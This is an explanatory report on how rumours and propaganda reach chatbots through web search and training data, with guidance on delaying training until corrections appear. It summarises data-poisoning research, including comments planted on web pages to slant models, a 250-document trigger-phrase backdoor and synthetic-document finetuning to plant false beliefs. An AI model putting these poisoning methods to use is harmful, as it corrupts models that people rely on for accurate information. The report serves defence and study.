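The links appeared in response to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Fourteen came from questions taken from NewsGuard's report and 20 from questions that Alyukov and colleagues had modelled on obscure Pravda stories. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. The researchers attribute the links to "data voids", topics that reliable sources have covered so little that search returns whatever exists. They also criticize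 NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

A later audit also found few Pravda links, but plenty of other Russian material. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined 300 responses from four chatbots in five languages. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 18% of the responses. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. Grok also cited individual X posts by pro-Russian influencers, which the audit did not count as state sources.

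The evidence for data voids does not rule out deliberate seeding. Riddle argued that the two sets of findings are compatible, and Lawfare described both accidental and deliberate cases. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids. They doubt that Pravda does so, because it translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, including on subjects that Western media have covered. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them.

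A study by the British think tank Demos points to a more deliberate effort by another organization, a fake human rights group that the EU and US have sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported that Demos tested five companies' models on 50 of the group's stories. All five models cited the group favourably, and 16.6% of responses treated its material in a way that could serve propaganda. Demos attributed the group's visibility partly to technical details that its operators had added to the documents. OpenAI replied that the model tested was a retired one for developers.

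Data voids explain the search results better than the idea that Pravda has captured the models. Neither side measured whether Pravda's articles have changed any model's weights, which is a separate question. Alyukov and colleagues chose their chatbots partly because these were connected to web search. The developers of TildeOpen excluded the Pravda network from their training text anyway, which was sensible because its articles offer a model little of value.

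### When a model rejects true news

A model can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true report because its training data is out of date. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Google's Gemini 3, wrote on X that the model kept giving the year as 2024. When he showed it recent news articles, it labelled them fake. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once the tool was on, the model found current news and revised its answer to 2025.

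A model may therefore reject a true report even when it is in the prompt. The articles Karpathy supplied contained the same sort of evidence as the search results, but the model treated them as an attempt to trick it. That tendency would be useful against a forged article about a closed swimming pool, but an operator who strengthens it to keep rumours out may also make the model reject true reports of surprising events.

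Full Fact recorded what may be another case, in which Grok attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its article, Grok dropped the remark but denied that Mamdani was mayor. He took office in January 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's training text ended. Full Fact did not identify the cause, but weights trained on text from before he took office would explain the denial, and a search could easily have corrected the remark without correcting the error about his office.

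### Agents that read feeds

In the cases so far, a chatbot searches once or a few times to answer a person's question. An agent works for longer without supervision. It can keep notes, exchange messages with other agents and publish its conclusions, so a false item may keep circulating after its source is gone.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built a simulated network to study this. A few agents, the fabricators, promote an invented claim and publish articles in support of it. In each round, the other agents search a shared simulated web, read messages from their neighbours and consult their own notes. Each then accepts the claim, rejects it or remains uncertain. Those that accept it write supporting articles, which other agents can find in the next round. The main measure is

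R = honest agents that accept the claim / all honest agents

where "honest" means only that nobody has instructed the agent to promote the claim. Yu and colleagues used 540 invented claims, from highly plausible to impossible, and ten language models. R reached 96.0% in the worst case. When the fabricators stopped posting, acceptance barely fell, because their articles and the other agents' notes remained. Corrective measures reduced it from 84.4% to 27.8%. Refutations aimed at the particular claim worked better than general precautions, but nothing eliminated the false belief.

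These rates probably overstate the danger on a real platform. The simulated web started with background pages on each topic but no fact-checks, so every claim began in something like a data void. The persistence of the falsehoods is more worrying, because blocking a page easily removes a falsehood from a chatbot's search results but does much less once agents have copied the claim into their notes and articles.

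Agents can be misled even without false posts. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents selections of true material about six events that people had discussed on Twitter. One selection placed a police officer at the start of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris and later reported the officer's death. The agent concluded that the officer was the first victim, although neither fact establishes the order of the deaths. Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models tested accepted the unsupported claim more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents took a majority vote or another model reviewed their reports.

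Hu and colleagues measured whether agents accepted claims that the evidence did not establish. Such claims can still be true, so the figures are not rates of believing falsehoods. But the experiment shows a weakness in checking posts one at a time, since every post in it would pass. Hu and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks whether the posts directly support the conclusion. Telling the agents its verdict improved their accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

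### What search hides about the weights

An audit run with search switched on can't reveal what is in a model's weights. Perplexity debunked every false claim in NewsGuard's August 2024 test and repeated almost half of them a year later, according to The Decoder. The scores alone can't show whether its model, its search system or its instructions had changed. When a French newspaper reported high error rates for Mistral's chatbot, Mistral pointed to the difference between assistants with and without web search, according to Euronews (2025).

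Good scores are also ambiguous, because search can hide what a model learned in training. In the Stanford HAI test with altered questions, Grok 4 detected 59% of the false premises, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Sonnet, yet it gave the most correct answers. Its search often found the right facts even when it had missed the mistake in the question. Similarly, a model that has learned a rumour in training can pass an audit while search finds the correction, then repeat the rumour when search fails. Switching search off would expose the rumour, but measuring how much a particular set of posts changed the weights requires control over the training text, which no outside auditor of a commercial chatbot has.

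## How much exposure to a false claim changes a model

Researchers control exposure by training models themselves on text to which they have added a known amount of falsehood. They measure this amount, the dose, in passages or as a share of all the tokens in the training run. Most of their models are far smaller than a commercial chatbot, so the numbers below are better evidence of what kinds of exposure matter than of how any particular product would respond.

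### Why repetition counts

Because next-word training takes no account of truth, it pushes a model towards matching how often each continuation occurs. Suppose that a share q of the posts about the swimming pool end the sentence "the pool is" with "closed", and the rest end it with "open". If the model gives "closed" a probability of p and "open" the remainder, its average loss on that word is

−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

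This is lowest when p equals q. If nine posts in ten repeat the rumour, the best prediction gives "closed" a probability of 90%, whether or not the rumour is true. A rumour that 900 accounts copied from one another counts as much in this sum as 900 separate eyewitness reports.

Each copy of a claim has less effect as the model learns. When "closed" is the next word, training raises the model's raw score for it in proportion to 1 − p, so a copy raises the score about ten times as much when p is 1% as when p is 90%. The early copies should therefore cause most of the change. Real training never settles exactly at p = q, because the same weights are also used to predict millions of unrelated sentences and already reflect earlier training.

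Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, compare this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly, even when they know it is false. They offer the comparison only as an analogy, and the arithmetic does not depend on it.

### A formula for belief

To measure the effect, Churina and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to a true answer and to a false one after the same prompt:

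belief = log p(true answer | prompt) − log p(false answer | prompt)

A positive value means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. One of their questions asks for the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth, with "puck" as the true answer and "ball" as the false one. Suppose a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.60 and "ball" 0.03 (these figures are invented). Its belief is log 0.60 − log 0.03, or about 3.0, so "puck" is 20 times as probable as "ball". If training on false text changes the probabilities to 0.10 for "puck" and 0.40 for "ball", the belief falls to about −1.4, and "ball" becomes four times as probable as "puck".

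The formula can show a change before any answer changes. A model whose margin falls from 3.0 to 0.2 still answers "puck", but a little more exposure would change its answer. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, found such a drop after training a small model on false capital cities. Among the facts the model still got right, the average margin in favour of the true capital had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15.

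This measure compares only two answers, so a model could score well while giving most of its probability to a third, such as "disc". Longer answers also tend to score lower, because each additional token adds a negative term to the log probability. Tian and Rizoiu therefore divide by the number of tokens, so their margins are per token.

### Fifty-two facts and their false versions

Churina and colleagues paired simple facts with plausible errors, such as Paris and Marseille as the capital of France. They wrote up each version in several styles, including social media captions, forum posts and news reports. They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, on text about 52 of these pairs. False statements made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text.

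With a tenth of the statements false, the models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases. At a half, the figure was 27 to 33%. At nine tenths and above it was over 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract attaches "over 55%" to the whole range from a half upward, which overstates the result at a half.)

The share of answers that were neither clearly true nor clearly false stayed at roughly 25 to 35% whatever the dose, so the false text moved answers from the true version to the false one rather than simply making the models less certain. Excluding the ambiguous answers, the false version accounted for about one in nine at the lowest dose, roughly two in five when half the statements were false, and at least seven in ten when nine tenths were. These shares are fairly close to the frequencies in the text, as the loss formula would suggest. What the models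 had read earlier about Paris and cheetahs seems to have given them only modest protection.

Even when every statement was false, more than a third of the answers were something other than the planted error. Answers about concrete, widely known facts changed more than answers about specialised or dated ones, so an operator can't assume that famous facts are safe.

Preferences tended to hold steady over many checkpoints, then flip within a few. With only false text, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps of four passages each, which is about 4,000 passages, or 77 for each fact. The paper equates this with 100,000 tokens, but its stated settings imply up to a million. The scoring may explain part of the suddenness, since a score that drifts steadily from 3 to −3 changes sign only once. Either way, a test that records only right and wrong answers can give little warning of a change.

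Churina and colleagues also looked at where in the model the change happens. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each revising an internal state, and the last produces the answer. They used the logit lens, which converts the state after each layer into scores for possible next words, as if the model had to answer at that point. In the 3-billion-weight model, which has 36 layers, the change was concentrated in the last dozen or so. On the question about the fastest animal, the altered model's scores still favoured the cheetah up to about layer 28, then shifted sharply towards the tiger.

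When the researchers copied an unaltered model's internal state into a single late layer of the altered model, it preferred the true answer again in up to 56.8% of cases. The paper offers two interpretations that are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, the falsehood replaces the stored fact, but the appendix suggests that the fact may survive while the last steps from stored knowledge to answer go wrong. The cheetah example fits the second interpretation, but the averages don't settle the question, because in the middle layers they are close to zero and the results vary widely between questions.

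Much more exposure to a false claim may also change how a model represents the claim internally. Researchers who want to plant a false belief on purpose, for instance to test whether an audit can find it, use synthetic document finetuning. They train a model on thousands of invented articles, scripts and textbook passages, all written as if the falsehood were true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, made 25 such models from Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 documents about a single false fact for each. They then searched the middle layers for traces of words such as "false" and "mistaken". Those words appeared when a model repeated other falsehoods, but not when it repeated the one it had been trained on. The training also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

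The main weakness of *Layer of Truth* as a guide to live updates is that it trained models only on statements about the 52 items, which no operator would do. When asked to justify their false answers, models at first gave fluent explanations, such as that helium has the atomic number 4 because it has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps of this narrow training, some could only repeat themselves, and one wrote "5 × 6 = 25" ten times.

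The experiment's "tenth" and "half", however, are shares of the statements about a subject, which the dose alone does not measure. A viral claim can make up a tiny share of an update's tokens but a very large share of the update's text about that subject. When a rumour about an obscure person breaks, almost every post that names the person may repeat it.

### The bushfire posts

Only one published experiment appears to have used real viral posts. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. The number came from a police report of legal action, including cautions, against 183 people for fire-related matters. Police had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

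Tian and Rizoiu trained each copy of a model on one of three sets of text: the misleading posts, corrected versions of the same posts, or neutral background. Each copy received 256,000 tokens, with the test passages in the same positions. The researchers repeated every condition three times with different random settings. (The appendix identifies the model as Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the main text refers to the newer Qwen3.5.) The 100 misleading passages averaged 45 tokens, about the length of a post, and totaled 4,500 tokens, or 1.76% of the text.

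The researchers then gave each copy 12 prompts about the fires, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing. None contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson. Models trained on the misleading posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson. Models trained on neutral text did so in 1 of 36, and those trained on corrected text in 3 of 36. Thirteen of the 15 answers came from prompts that did not mention arson. Requests for a briefing produced the claim most often, in seven of nine answers.

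The effect ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across the three repetitions, but neither control exceeded 1 of 12 in any of them. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed about the arrest claim every time.

Seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, and others put the arrests at 13, 18 or 133. The models had learned that police arrested arsonists but often not how many, so searching their answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones.

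To find out which part of the posts taught the claim, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. They trained three models on each combination and asked each model four questions:

| Number in the passages | Legal wording | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
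| 183 | charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Models trained on the "arrested" passages learned the arrest story whether the number beside it was true or false. They never gave the accurate account, that the people were charged, while models trained on the "charged" passages gave it in at least half of their answers.

At this level of exposure, a small model learns who did what to whom more reliably than it learns figures, even from accurate passages. In the main experiment, 18 of the 36 answers from models trained on the corrected posts gave a wrong number of people charged, often 14 instead of 24. Models trained on the misleading posts gave a wrong number about as often (17 answers). Models trained on neutral text did so far less often (2), partly because they had less to say on the subject.

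A model may also retain a figure only temporarily. When the researchers asked directly how many people had been charged over deliberate fires, the models trained on the misleading posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training, but in only 3 of 48 at the end. Most of the replies that had initially given 183 had changed to 133.

When the prompt correctly described the different categories of legal action, the arrest claim no longer appeared in any of the misled models' 12 answers. This is somewhat reassuring for a service that combines retrained weights with live search, provided that the search finds the right page.

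In a single run with 25 misleading passages (0.44% of the tokens), the model asserted arrests in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 of 12 in the matching run at the full dose of 100 passages (1.76%). One run can't establish that a quarter of the exposure is as bad as the whole, but it suggests that 100 passages is not the threshold. Although both doses are modest numbers of posts, they are very large shares of the training data, since few news stories make up even 0.44% of a month's update.

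### Much smaller shares, from the start of training

The evidence for shares closer to those in real training text comes from models trained from scratch. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how comments planted on web pages could affect a model. (The section on choosing sources covers how many such comments get past a developer's filters.) They wrote 60 short exchanges for each of three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus. All 60 favoured the same company, for reasons such as safety or comfort. For each pair, they mixed 40 exchanges into ordinary web text and kept the other 20 for testing.

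The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights, and the slanted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The score measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence with the favoured name than to the same sentence with the rival's. Without slanted text, the score was between 52% and 55%, close to chance. In the largest model, it rose from 52.5% to 63.7% with 0.001% slanted text and to 71.5% with 0.1%.

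At the smallest share, the effect grew with the size of the model, from 3.0 points at 65 million weights to 11.2 at 1.3 billion. It would be easy to conclude that larger models are more gullible. But each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so a fixed share meant 20 times as much slanted text for the largest as for the smallest. Converting the shares into counts of tokens removes most of the difference:

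| Weights | Share of tokens | Slanted tokens (approx.) | Rise in score, in points | Rise left after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
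| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The rise measured before instruction tuning follows the amount of slanted text, with some scatter, and hardly depends on the model's size or the amount of other text. The effect also levels off. The model in the last row was trained on 20 times as many slanted tokens as the 65-million-weight model at the same share, but its rise was almost the same. The slanted text came from only 40 distinct exchanges for each pair of rivals, so even the smaller doses were repetitive, much as exposure to a viral post is.

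Instruction tuning then removed most of the slant, especially in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the slanted text was plain prose without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", no measurable effect remained in the largest model.

Instruction tuning may not remove a viral falsehood from a model. Graf and colleagues planted only a mild preference between two brands, in models that had no settled preference to begin with, and they did not test facts. In the updates by Öncel and colleagues described earlier, models with up to 8 billion weights kept what they had learned from recent text through instruction tuning. If recent true facts survive that stage, false ones may well survive it too.

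In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and inserted 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

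The 250-document experiment tested a triggered behaviour, though people often cite it as if that many documents could make a model believe anything. The difference affects how many documents are needed. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training text, so adding clean text did not contradict what the model had learned about it. A false claim about the capital of France has to compete with every true statement on the subject, and a larger collection contains more of those. The near-constant count therefore probably applies best to claims that no other text addresses yet. Many viral falsehoods start out that way, but applying the result to them is an inference that Souly and colleagues did not test.

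In their smaller experiments, the model needed more harmful documents to learn the behaviour when many of them appeared in the same training step. The researchers suggest that learning depends on how many separate steps include some harmful text. If so, 500 copies of a rumour scattered through an update would affect the model more than the same 500 in one block. Developers normally shuffle their training text, which scatters the copies.

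Alber and colleagues (2025) made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training text, the same as the lowest share that Graf and colleagues used. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarizes the work, harmful completions to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Prompts written to draw out harm test the worst case, so the figure does not predict how often an ordinary patient's question would get a false answer.

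### What a viral post amounts to

These numbers make it possible to estimate the dose that a rumour delivers, at least roughly. Suppose an operator updates a model on 2 billion tokens of platform data, and 50,000 of the posts repeat a false claim in about 40 tokens each. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The claim then makes up

50,000 × 40 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.1% of the tokens

Most of those posts will be copies. If the operator removes them and 500 distinct versions remain, the share becomes

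500 × 40 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.001% of the tokens

According to the table above, 2 million tokens of slanted text is close to the level where more exposure stops having an effect, and 20,000 tokens is below the smallest dose tested. By this measure, removing copies looks very effective.

The bushfire study suggests the opposite. Tian and Rizoiu used 100 passages to put a false story into two out of five answers, and 500 versions would be five times as many passages, with more than four times as many tokens. But the false passages' share of the training tokens was nearly 1,800 times larger in their study, because the other training text came to only about 250,000 tokens. They also tested the models at the end of that short run. In an update of 2 billion tokens, a model would process millions of tokens on other subjects between one version of the rumour and the next. Souly and colleagues found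 that further clean training slowly weakened a planted behaviour, so some of the effect might wear off before the update ended. Nobody has published the experiment that would decide between these two estimates, which would put several hundred reworded versions of one claim into a large update made of real posts.

The dose also doesn't account for posts that contradict the claim. Suppose that 5,000 posts in the same update deny the rumour. Before the operator removes copies, false posts outnumber denials ten to one, and a model that matched those frequencies would give the false version a probability of about 91%. If 300 of the denials are distinct, removing copies leaves 500 false posts and 300 denials, and the probability falls to about 63%. The false version is still in the majority, even though the number of tokens asserting it has fallen a hundredfold. To judge the risk from a claim,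 an operator therefore needs to know both how much text asserts it and what share of the text on that subject does.

### Evidence from deployed models

No published study appears to have measured a commercial chatbot's weights absorbing a claim while it was trending, but there is evidence that deployed models retain other kinds of dubious text.

The most thorough work is on government propaganda. Waight, Yang and colleagues reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026) that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from such material, the models supplied the second half 3 to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for general web text. Messing, a co-author, later repeated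 the test on newer models with 2,000 phrases, half of them from state media, and found much higher rates.

A model's ability to complete a slogan doesn't show that the slogan affects its other answers, so Waight and colleagues also ran a training experiment. They further pretrained Llama-2-13b, an open model with 13 billion weights, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers nearly 80% of the time. The change was in tone and slant, though, and the source was years of steady repetition by a state, unlike a rumour that fades within a week.

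The earlier dispute over the Pravda network left open whether its articles had changed any model's weights. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) partly answers this. It reports that researchers found the network's content in Common Crawl and, in some cases, could get a major open model to reproduce such propaganda almost word for word. So some of it has reached the weights of at least one model. This doesn't show whether that model would assert the claims in reply to a plain question.

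Even a meaningless error can last for years once it enters the training text. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, gave models extracts from scientific papers that contained the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy". GPT-3 consistently completed the extracts with the term, but its predecessor GPT-2 did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Almost nobody had reason to publish a denial of a meaningless phrase, so little text contradicted it.

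For claims that people do contest, the indirect evidence is more encouraging. The *VeriTaS* (2026) benchmark tests how well models judge real claims that fact-checkers have reviewed. Without web search, the models' average squared error rose from about 0.6 for claims from before their knowledge cutoff to more than 0.8 for later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. The models therefore judged the earlier claims better. If training on a period's text mainly taught them its rumours, they should have judged those claims worse. But by the time developers collected most of that text, the fact-checks had also been published. Training on posts from the first hours of a rumour would expose a model to the claim without the correction.

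## How long to wait before training on a claim

An operator can hold each post for some days before adding it to an update, to allow time for rumours to be corrected. The delay helps only if someone publishes a correction in that time, and the operator checks for it before training and leaves the false post out. The right delay depends on how fast corrections arrive, how many false claims are ever corrected, and how much it matters if the model learns true news late.

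### How fast false claims spread

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017 carrying claims that fact-checking organizations had judged. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for the poster's followers and the age of the account. Removing bots did not change the conclusions. Because fact-checkers' choice of claims could have skewed the sample, three students also judged 13,240 chains that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical.

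Later studies have had mixed results. Juul and Ugander reanalysed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), comparing only chains of equal size. The differences in shape almost vanished, which suggests that false claims spread in much the same way as true ones but are more infectious. An operator therefore can't expect to spot a falsehood from the pattern of its retweets. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) found the opposite of the original result. Among posts that Twitter users had checked, misleading ones received 36.62% fewer retweets, which may be partly because those users tend to check accounts with many followers. A smaller Chilean study, *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), had a result similar to that of Vosoughi and colleagues. False content took two hours to reach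 a size that true content took six hours to reach. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) described four recent experiments in which people were more likely to share true messages than false ones. Whether true or false claims spread more seems to depend heavily on which claims the researchers collect.

An operator can set a delay without settling that dispute, because the right delay depends on how much people post before the correction arrives. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, followed 237,677 posts on X for 36 hours each. On average, half of a post's reposts came within about six hours, and few corrections arrive that quickly.

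### How long Community Notes take

Community Notes are short corrections that volunteers on X write and rate. X shows a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and the note's status becomes final two weeks after someone writes it.

Chuai and colleagues found that notes appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post, but the mean was 61.4 hours. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found a median of 15.3 hours and a mean of 65.7 hours for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. The means are much higher because a minority of notes arrive many days late.

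Most misleading posts never get a visible note. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) found that only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note had a helpful one during the programme's first four years. One post by Donald Trump attracted 90 notes, and X displayed none of them. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* examined 894 tweets that European fact-checkers had found false or misleading around the 2024 European elections. By that November, 11.7% had a note or a warning label, 19.5% had disappeared, and 68.8% showed no sign of action. Maldita.es' *Faster and more useful* (2025) found notes on 15% of false election tweets. Coverage also varies by language, and Denmark had 32 times as many notes per user as Hungary.

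Holding posts for longer would help few stalled notes pass. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, rebuilt X's main scoring method and looked at notes that had failed only its helpfulness threshold. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. But among those old enough to judge, 68.8% received no ratings from established raters after their third day.

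The older timings probably overstate today's wait. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, and the team that runs the programme says this helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86%. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the team's own AI writer was first to propose a note on 60% of posts. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that health posts waited a median of 10.4 hours for a first note, which then waited another 7.2 hours for a verdict. Faster writing shortens only the first wait, because human raters still decide which notes X shows. In Laprevotte's data, which run to August 2026, X still published only about one note in ten.

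Replies can warn of a misleading post much earlier than notes. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), the first reply disputing a misleading post came after a median of six minutes. A single such reply is weak evidence, since they also appear under posts that never receive a note. But by the time a first note would typically arrive, posts that later displayed a note had a median of 15.5 fact-checking replies, compared with 4 for posts that attracted no notes. An operator could therefore wait longer before training on posts with many such replies.

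### How long fact-checkers take

*Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) examined fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections. Most studies start from fact-checkers' archives, which leave out the rumours nobody checked. Only 63 of the 135 rumours (47%) ever received a fact-check. The first fact-check came a median of four days after the rumour appeared, and for 32% of the checked rumours it took more than a week. By the time of the median fact-check, 79% of the posts about the rumours had already appeared.

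Coverage varied by type of rumour. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only 19% of those about people being kept from voting, which often rest on personal testimony. How widely a rumour spread in its first day barely predicted whether it would get a fact-check.

Of the posts about rumours that fact-checkers had covered, 1.2% contained or linked to a fact-check. Some of the other posts also disputed the rumours, but an operator who waited a month and then trained on everything would still give the model more than 80 posts without a fact-check for each one that had one. Next-word training tends to reproduce how often claims appear in the text, so the operator has to use the fact-checks to find and remove the false posts.

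### A simple model of the delay

The following model is an illustration, and its starting numbers are invented. For a delay of d days, the expected loss per claim is

loss = s·d + h·(q∞ + q0·e^(−d/τ))

Here s is the harm from each day that the model's knowledge is out of date, and h is the harm from learning a falsehood. Of all claims, q0 is the share that are false but will eventually be corrected, and q∞ is the share that are false and will never be corrected. The typical correction time is τ (tau), and after τ days about 63% of the eventual corrections have arrived.

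One more day of waiting costs s. It also reduces the expected harm, at a rate of (h·q0/τ)·e^(−d/τ) per day, which falls as the remaining corrections become fewer. The best delay is the point at which the two are equal:

best d = τ·ln(h·q0 / (s·τ))

If h·q0 is smaller than s·τ, the formula gives a negative number and the operator should not wait. With τ = 2 days, q0 = 0.1, h = 100 and s = 1, waiting at first prevents 5 units of harm a day and loses 1 unit a day. The harm prevented falls to 1 unit a day after about 3.2 days, so that is the best delay.

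The measured lags can now replace the invented ones. On an exponential curve like this one, τ equals the mean wait, or the median wait divided by 0.69. The table uses an invented rate of one false claim in every five. Its coverage figures come from Science Feedback for notes and from Wack and colleagues for fact-checks.

| Source of corrections | τ in days | False claims ever corrected | Best delay, h = 100 | False claims that still get through | Best delay, h = 1,000 |
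|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2 | 50% | 3.2 days | 60% | 7.8 days |
| Notes, using the median of 15.3 hours | 0.9 | 12% | 0.9 days | 93% | 3.0 days |
| Notes, using the mean of 65.7 hours | 2.7 | 12% | no delay | 100% | 5.9 days |
| Fact-checks, using the median of 4 days | 5.8 | 47% | 2.8 days | 82% | 16.1 days |

Slower corrections can make the best delay shorter, because each extra day of waiting catches fewer falsehoods. Fact-checks take about three times as long as the invented corrections, and the best delay for them is slightly shorter. With the invented values of h, q0 and s, the best delay is never more than about 3.7 days, and there is no point in waiting if τ is 10 days or more.

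The value placed on harm, h, matters more than the precise lag. Multiplying h by ten adds 2.3·τ days, so the delay for fact-checks goes from under three days to more than two weeks. An operator might reasonably choose a high h for medical claims and a low one for football transfers.

Waiting longer does not reduce q∞. Even an operator who waited for every fact-check would train on 53% of the false claims in the last row, because nobody publishes corrections for that 53%.

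The rows for notes are probably too pessimistic. Science Feedback counted single tweets, whereas Wack and colleagues counted whole rumours, and one note can expose every copy of a claim if the operator can match the copies. Science Feedback also took its tweets from fact-checkers' files, so an operator using both those files and notes would have caught them. Deletions also help if the operator fetches each post again when the hold ends. Chuai and colleagues found that 17.3% of posts with a visible note had been deleted, compared with 9.8% of those without one.

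### Daily or weekly updates

The delay is only part of the time it takes for news to reach the weights. Suppose that the operator updates the model every T days, and ignore the time that training takes. Just after an update, the newest material in the weights is d days old. Just before the next update it is d + T days old, so its average age is

d + T/2

That comes to d + 3.5 days for weekly updates and d + 0.5 days for daily ones. Updating daily instead of weekly therefore saves three days, whatever the delay.

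Much of that saving disappears if the operator chooses the best delay for each schedule. A weekly update takes in a week of posts, which have waited 3.5 days on average before any deliberate hold. With the invented values from above, averaging the correction term over those posts gives a best hold of about 0.7 days for weekly updates and 2.7 days for daily ones. The newest material is then 4.2 days old on average with weekly updates and 3.2 days old with daily ones. Updating seven times as often therefore makes the material only about one day newer.

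The length of the wait hardly matters for a developer on a slower schedule. The Grok models described earlier came into use four to eight months after their training text ended, so waiting a week before training on a claim would add little to that delay.

### Settled facts in the weights, recent ones from search

An operator can train only on claims that have had time to attract corrections and use live search for anything newer. Search reduces the harm from each day of delay. In the formula, dividing s by ten has the same effect as multiplying h by ten, and it raises the best delay in the invented example from 3.2 days to 7.8. A delay of two weeks would be a sensible starting point, since by then X has displayed most of the notes it ever will and, on the curve used here, about nine in ten of the eventual fact-checks have appeared.

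Under this arrangement, search can still fetch fresh rumours, but the operator can block a bad post at once. The arrangement also depends on the model accepting what search finds, which it may not do. An early version of Gemini 3 dismissed real news articles as fake.

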